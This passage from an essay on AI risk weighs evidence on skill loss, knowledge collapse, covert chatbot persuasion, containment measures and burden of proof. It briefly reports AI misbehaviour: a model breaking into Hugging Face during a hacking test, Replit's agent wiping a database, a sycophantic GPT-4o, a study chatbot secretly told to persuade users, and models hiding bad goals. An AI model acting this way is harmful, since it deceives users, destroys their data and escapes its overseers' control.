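People who can't do a job without AI can't take over when the AI fails. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that societies have recovered from past technological change largely by learning new skills. In the toy model, widespread skill loss would be a harm in itself and would also lower $r$, the rate of repair.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, reports the best-known experiment. The researchers asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

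The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, although the company describes it as 17% lower. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check an AI's code. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily have been chance.

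Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. Four who let it write everything averaged 39%, and four who relied on it to fix their errors averaged 24%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who handed over the work may have been less interested in learning.

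The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it shows only that people learned less in one session, not that they would lose a skill over years. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found a similar short-term effect in randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI improved their performance on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, but afterwards they did worse without it and gave up more often.

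Some evidence from medicine suggests that using AI may weaken skills people already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who used AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

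A later Norwegian trial didn't find the same thing. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found sizeable polyps in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but it barely changed after adjustment for differences between patients. Both studies used image-recognition software rather than LLMs.

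AI can get in the way of learning, but whether it weakens the skills of trained people is unclear. Fan says nobody has shown that skills have eroded across a whole population. Some loss would also be harmless, since a programmer who forgets the details of a library can look them up again. But hospital staff who forget how to order medicines by hand may not realize it until an outage, when they need to do it.

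### Narrower knowledge

AI systems increasingly learn from text that other AI systems wrote. Each generation of models could lose some of the rarer ideas of the last, until both the models and the people who rely on them are left with a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas. Researchers call this knowledge collapse.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether using more models reduces this collapse. They took copies of a small language model and trained each on a different part of a collection of Wikipedia text. They pooled the text the copies generated, divided it among the copies and trained them again, for ten rounds. The total amount of text stayed the same, so each copy in a group of 16 got a sixteenth of it. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real text.

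A single model did best at first, since it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. A group of 16 started badly and improved. Over all ten rounds, groups of four did best on average. Increasing the single model's size from 125 million to 350 million parameters made it decline more steeply. Adding 10% of the original human text in each round helped, but having more models helped more.

The experiment is decent evidence that a model trained on its own output gets worse, and that variety slows the decline, but it is weak evidence about society. Developers can filter their data and keep the human text they already have, and today's models are thousands of times larger than those in the experiment. LLMs have also improved enormously in mathematics and programming while AI-written text has spread across the web. Most importantly, the experiment measured how well models predict Wikipedia,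 and people's knowledge could grow or shrink regardless of that score.

### Mass persuasion

AI can change people's minds in experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 changed political opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message the same model had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation about a real petition made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

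All these people had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot as part of a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examined a chatbot that quietly pushes a view on people using it for other things, which is closer to the worry about small harms adding up.

Researchers built a chatbot similar to the commercial ones, and 3,160 Americans spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others had the ordinary version, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

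| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

If opinions follow a bell curve, hidden persuasion would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the open conversation would move them to the 64th. The one-point change in support was too small to distinguish from zero.

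Hidden persuasion failed mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, which raised the figure to 60%. Even if the whole effect came from those 60%, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations per person, far below the effect of one open conversation.

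The study also included seven surveys during the eight weeks to check whether the effect was growing. They showed no clear sign that it was, although most people had seen little persuasion by then.

Even open persuasion may not build up very far. Suppose that a person has one persuasive conversation a month, each has the same immediate effect $e$, and 40% of any effect survives each month. The total then approaches

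$$e(1+0.4+0.4^2+\cdots)=\frac{e}{1-0.4}\approx1.7e$$

Years of such conversations would have less than twice the effect of the first one. The real limit is probably higher, because the effect that remains after a month may fade more slowly afterwards, but persuasion that fades can't accumulate indefinitely.

A change of one percentage point could decide a close election, and a chatbot company could try to influence hundreds of millions of people. But users can choose rival chatbots, and an open campaign would be easy to notice. Even if the average effect is small, a minority may be much more easily influenced, such as the people in crisis counted in OpenAI's estimates.

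### The missing threshold

None of these experiments comes close to showing a civilisation losing its ability to recover. The accumulative account needs more evidence that the harms are large enough across a whole society, that they make each other worse, and that together they pass a point of no return. Kasirzadeh leaves estimating that threshold to other work, and says researchers still need to model how the feedback changes over time and check the models against historical data.

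The direction of the feedback is as uncertain as its strength. Suppose that each round of harm leads to $g$ times as much new harm in the next round. For $g$ between −1 and 1, the total is

$$1+g+g^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-g}$$

times the original harm. If $g$ is 0.5, the total is twice the original. If it is 0.9, the total is ten times as large, and at 1 or above there is no limit. But harm can also provoke a correction. If $g$ is −0.5, the total is a third smaller than the original harm.

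Bales accepts that this can happen, as when a dramatic AI accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Bales sets such cases aside because the paper explores how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA engineers study the ways a mission might fail. That is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show whether $g$ is positive, let alone close to 1.

### Objections and replies

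Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the work of Kasirzadeh, and of Kulveit and colleagues, has a basic flaw: it includes only feedback that makes matters worse (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. But people have fought back against technologies that threatened them, from the Luddites who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Countries also have very different laws and institutions, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

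Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken resistance. A government with good enough surveillance might stop protests before they start, and a country that refused to use AI might fall behind its rivals. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites and similar movements often had little lasting effect. He also thinks the fear of powerful AI could itself cause severe social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives, so adaptation may prevent a slow decline and still be violent.

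Another objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid did. But Covid is an awkward example for her case, because it killed many millions of people and damaged economies without causing civilisation to collapse. Research and vaccines also spread through those global connections.

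The hardest objection to answer is that one could make the same argument about almost any important technology. The printing press spread religious propaganda, weakened established authorities and probably contributed to the wars that devastated Europe over the next two centuries. Someone in 1620 could have described a set of interacting harms with no obvious end. Europe eventually recovered, and few people now think printing was a mistake.

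Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason to think AI could differ from earlier machines. Those machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, so institutions still needed people, whereas AI might replace human thought in nearly every role. But this reasoning doesn't apply to LLMs that lack general intelligence. If models keep large gaps in their abilities, people will keep filling those gaps, and AI looks much more like earlier machines such as the printing press.

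Researchers may also have missed the harm because it is hard to see. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out that a dangerous answer leaves a record that someone can inspect, while a gradual loss of independent judgement may not. If a lonely person talks to a chatbot more and more, the chatbot could be making them lonelier, or they could be using it because they are lonely. These difficulties are a good reason to run longer studies, but they aren't evidence of harm, and Li, Jiang and Liu don't treat them as such.

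### What would count against it

In the toy model, a society recovers more slowly even from small shocks as it nears its tipping point, so recovery times offer one test of the account. Half the effect of a small shock disappears in about three and a half years with no continuing damage, but in about 17 years with new damage of 4.8% a year. The account would be supported if hospitals, companies and governments that rely heavily on AI took steadily longer to recover from outages, cyberattacks and epidemics. It would be evidence against the account if they recovered as fast as similar ones that don't.

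Skills are easier to test. Fan proposes linking records of people's AI use, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. If people who had used AI heavily for five or ten years could still work without it, or could quickly relearn how, one of the main reasons to expect a lower rate of repair would disappear.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking gradual disempowerment through labour's share of the economy, AI's share, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. If AI took over a large part of the economy and wages held up, the process would not be happening as they describe. If labour's share fell sharply but governments still protected citizens' rights and paid for schools and hospitals, that would be evidence against the central claim that institutions serve people because they need them.

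Such tests can refute the account only if it includes dates. Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulating risk has no units on its time axis, so a society doing well in 2035 could still be about to collapse in 2040 without contradicting the account. Anyone using the account to forecast would have to say beforehand which measures should get worse, by how much, and by when.

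## Why the damage might stay limited

The most developed case against expecting a catastrophe comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They expect AI to keep improving but think people exaggerate how much the speed matters, because a better model has little effect until someone builds a product on it and other people change how they work.

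### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide this process into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into an application for a particular job. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use the application, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which sometimes happens only after organisations and laws have changed. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

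In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complicated models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was of little use to doctors who hadn't yet noticed the problem.

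Driving is another example. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a million games does no harm. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because nobody could let them learn from a million crashes.

This argument doesn't depend on AI hitting a limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. That makes the theory hard to test with benchmarks, but one can test it by watching how fast people adopt AI for consequential tasks. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan allows that the framework might stop applying after a discontinuity, such as AI taking over the research that improves AI.

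The guide also places AI's risks in deployment rather than development. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, because it happened during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not yet released. The damage was small, but slow adoption did not prevent the break-in.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. An attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before using a new model.

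They propose to address misuse through resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They think the main defences should be outside the model, because the model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud regardless of who wrote the message. The equivalent in biology is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to dangerous materials.

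They are much more sceptical of nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions would also leave more people dependent on the same few models, which would make correlated failures worse.

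There is some precedent for their optimism. In the internet's early years, worms spread around the world and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Software companies improved their browsers, operating systems and patching, and paid people to report flaws, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Programs that search for flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and they became standard tools for defenders. But the two researchers admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

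A delay of even a few months also helps hospitals and others that are slow to install fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

The bigger weakness is that resilience requires many agencies, companies and local governments to spend money and cooperate, and some of its advocates say the US government is bad at arranging this. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) still called resilience the most neglected defence. So the damage may stay limited only if people do work they have mostly put off.

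The original essay also concedes an exception when control is extremely concentrated. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the company's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for the loss.

The computer scientist Cal Newport reaches a similar estimate of the danger but is much angrier with the AI companies. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that larger LLMs won't be nearly enough. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He considers the Hugging Face incident typical of what is coming, and blames OpenAI for removing restrictions from its agents and running them in a poorly isolated environment to do well on a hacking test.

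Newport calls such harms entirely avoidable because the companies could follow ordinary research precautions. But he thinks the companies are too committed to superintelligence to do so, and therefore wants outside intervention. This is a good argument that the damage could stay limited, but a weaker argument that it will. Like Marcus's objection to extinction scenarios, it is mostly about superintelligence, so it doesn't rule out a large accident caused by current models.

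### How fast people adopted AI by 2026

Consumers have adopted AI very quickly. OpenAI reached more than a billion weekly users in less than four years. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that having used a product is different from relying on it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are old, but *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) still describes the adoption of generative AI as normal to the point of being boring.

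Programming is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), the engineer who did most of the work thought it would once have taken a team a year or two.

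Rewriting existing software is unusually suitable for AI because the old program shows what the new one should do, and engineers can compare the two. But fast adoption of AI in programming weakens the protection that other industries get from caution. For example, a hospital that would never let an AI prescribe medicine may still run software that an AI recently wrote.

Medicine fits the theory well. In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts one year and covers only topical treatments, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and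 then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state announced two other pilots around the same time, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

Regulators have also tightly restricted self-driving cars. Waymo's cars don't run on a chatbot, but they are among the best examples of how AI enters a dangerous activity. The company tests on closed courses, then moves to public roads in phases. By November 2026 it allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California then banned its cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure and another had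 tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site and there was no collision.

Caution can also cause harm. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which *Fortune* reported in November, found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. If that comparison is fair, keeping Waymo's cars off some roads may cause more injuries than it prevents.

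The theory seems right about institutions that already have regulators and lawyers, but it is less convincing about individuals. Nolla's AI needs a doctor's approval to give its first hundred patients an acne cream, while anyone can ask ChatGPT whether to stop taking a psychiatric drug. People can rely on AI in a crisis even if no one has formally adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and the US military has already used AI to identify possible targets in war.

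*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies, because the effects could still speed up later. Even so, each year of slow adoption in medicine or electric power gives people more time to find faults before they can kill anyone.

### Containing a failure

Once a fault is doing damage, the total depends largely on how fast people respond. As a rough approximation,

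$$\text{damage}\approx h\,(t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{stop}})+c\,t_{\text{recover}}$$

where $h$ is the harm per hour while the fault is active, and $c$ is the cost per hour of doing without the system until it works again. Knight Capital's faulty trading software lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. If the losses came at a steady rate, an automatic halt after two minutes would have limited them to about $20 million. For CrowdStrike, most of the damage came from the last term, because the company withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes but recovery took over a week.

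In a staged release, the developer reduces $h$ by giving a new model to a few people first. Say a chatbot has a billion users and a new version would seriously harm one in 100,000 of them each week. Releasing it to 1% of users first would harm about 100 people in the first week instead of 10,000, and someone may notice the pattern. Staged release works badly for rarer faults. A mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of turning up among the 500 patients whose prescriptions Utah's doctors review. Staged release also fails if people like the fault, as the trial users of the flattering GPT-4o did. And a small trial can't show what happens when thousands of firms act on the same advice.

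If a fault gets through, the developer can withdraw the model, which shortens $t_{\text{stop}}$. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o once it began the rollback. Withdrawal can't recall open weights or reverse a payment, and it causes an outage for everyone who depends on the model. The best systems can switch to a safer mode of operation instead of stopping completely. Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market, although California's order covered only that state, and kept driving on city streets. That ended the immediate danger on freeways, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that it was the company's second freeway halt in the state that year, so earlier repairs evidently hadn't worked.

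Exchanges can halt trading automatically. A five-second pause helped end the worst of the 2010 flash crash, and regulators introduced further trading halts afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar circuit breakers for AI, which would stop a system when it crosses a set safety limit. A halt is most useful when the damage comes from speed and a computer can measure it, as with a falling price. It wouldn't make an insolvent bank solvent, and it wouldn't have helped when simulated LLM traders all relied on the same false commentary, unless someone had corrected the commentary during the pause. Bad medical advice has no market price that could trigger a halt, and a surgeon can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

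Backups can restore data that a model has deleted or damaged, as they did for Jason Lemkin after Replit's agent wiped his database. They have to be stored where the agent can't reach them, or it may delete them too. Gradual errors are harder to undo. If a hospital keeps 30 days of backups and an agent has been corrupting its dosage records for 40, every copy contains some of the errors. Backups also do nothing about data that a thief has already copied. After CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, customers often still had their data but couldn't start the computers they needed to use it.

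While the system is down, people can do some of its work by hand, which lowers $c$. The more trained people are left, the more $c$ falls. In the earlier example, hospitals place 2,000 orders for medicine a day. Each order might take three minutes by hand, so a day's orders would take 100 hours. Four pharmacists on eight-hour shifts could place about a third of them, so they would have to pick out the urgent ones. That might prevent deaths for a few days but not for months. Practice drills would show whether the staff still know how to place orders by hand.

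Having a second supplier shortens $t_{\text{recover}}$ when one company has an outage, but not when both companies' models make the same mistake. The second supplier also needs enough spare capacity to take on the extra traffic. If a provider with 40% of all traffic failed and its customers switched at once, its rivals would have to handle two-thirds more requests than usual.

These measures do much less to shorten $t_{\text{notice}}$, which may be months for a subtle fault. They also depend on the harm ending when the system stops, as it does with a bad trading program or a wrong dose. An engineered virus would go on spreading after the developer withdrew the model that helped to design it, and a war wouldn't end because a general switched off an AI adviser. Containment should therefore keep most software accidents far below a global catastrophe, but it gives little reason to dismiss biological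 or military risks.

### The burden of proof

Someone who finds all this reassuring might put the chance of a catastrophe at almost zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very low estimates deserve suspicion. They were writing about whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, but their reasoning applies to any safety argument. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and let $A$ mean that the argument is sound. Then

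$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

A safety report estimates only $P(X\mid A)$, the risk if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose the report puts this at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case. The total is

$$0.000001\times0.99+0.01\times0.01\approx0.0001$$

or about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

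Expert analyses sometimes contain serious errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The safety report for a collider on Long Island treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed this gap.

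The obvious objection is that the last number in the calculation is invented. It matters enormously:

| Assumed risk if the argument is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what this number should be. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. When two other researchers corrected the collider analysis, the estimated risk fell.

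Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of this objection. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophes have no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that policymakers shouldn't multiply these estimates by the harm extinction would cause and treat the result as a measurement.

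That seems right, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. The formula is most useful for checking claims of near certainty. It hardly affects larger estimates. Adding the same one in ten thousand to Righetti's estimate of a 1% yearly chance of an engineered epidemic would raise it to 1.01%.

A second, independent argument helps more than extra confidence in the first. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, both are wrong one time in 10,000. Assuming the same 1% risk of catastrophe when the arguments are wrong, the possibility of error then adds one in a million to the total risk instead of one in 10,000. This works only if the arguments are independent. Anthropic argues both that its models probably lack severe hidden misalignment and that its safeguards would prevent much of the harm if they had it. Both arguments might be wrong if a model is good enough at hiding bad goals.

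The two camps also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Ord and colleagues thought the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, shouldn't be treated as final, which puts the burden on the people running the experiment. Kapoor and Narayanan put it on people who want restrictions. They ask for a stronger justification when a rule targets harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who wouldn't cause them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

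The argument for a restriction may also be wrong, so the possibility of error doesn't automatically favour caution. A ban on open weights, for example, could deprive defenders of tools or leave everyone dependent on three companies. Ord and colleagues point out that dropping a pencil could conceivably destroy the world, but so could not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Such possibilities don't cancel when only one side has a plausible mechanism, as with engineered viruses.

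It makes sense to ask for less proof when a measure is cheap and easy to reverse. Screening DNA orders costs little, and a government could stop it later. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so a developer who publishes them should have a better safety argument than one who offers the same model through a website. A temporary delay also needs less justification than a permanent ban.

### Remote risks and present ones

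Worrying about unlikely disasters could do harm by drawing attention away from existing problems. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, cited in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), was titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) made a milder version of the argument. It accepted that developers would eventually have to deal with existential risk, but argued that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their limited time on more urgent harms. It based this partly on the claim that AI progress had slowed, which has not held up.

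Narayanan and Kapoor think that inequality, job losses, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophes if AI is a normal technology. Newport adds that developers who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race can become careless about the damage they do now.

Brookings doesn't show that remote risks took money or attention away from present ones. Some work also addresses both. A hospital that practises working without its computers is better prepared for both an ordinary ransomware attack and an AI failure. The objection is strongest against scenarios that need a superintelligence, and weaker against hacking, which models already help criminals do.

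Safety teams have limited time and can neglect common harms. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it was already testing whether new models could help people make biological weapons, but it had no test for sycophancy. It could have added one without dropping the biological weapons tests.
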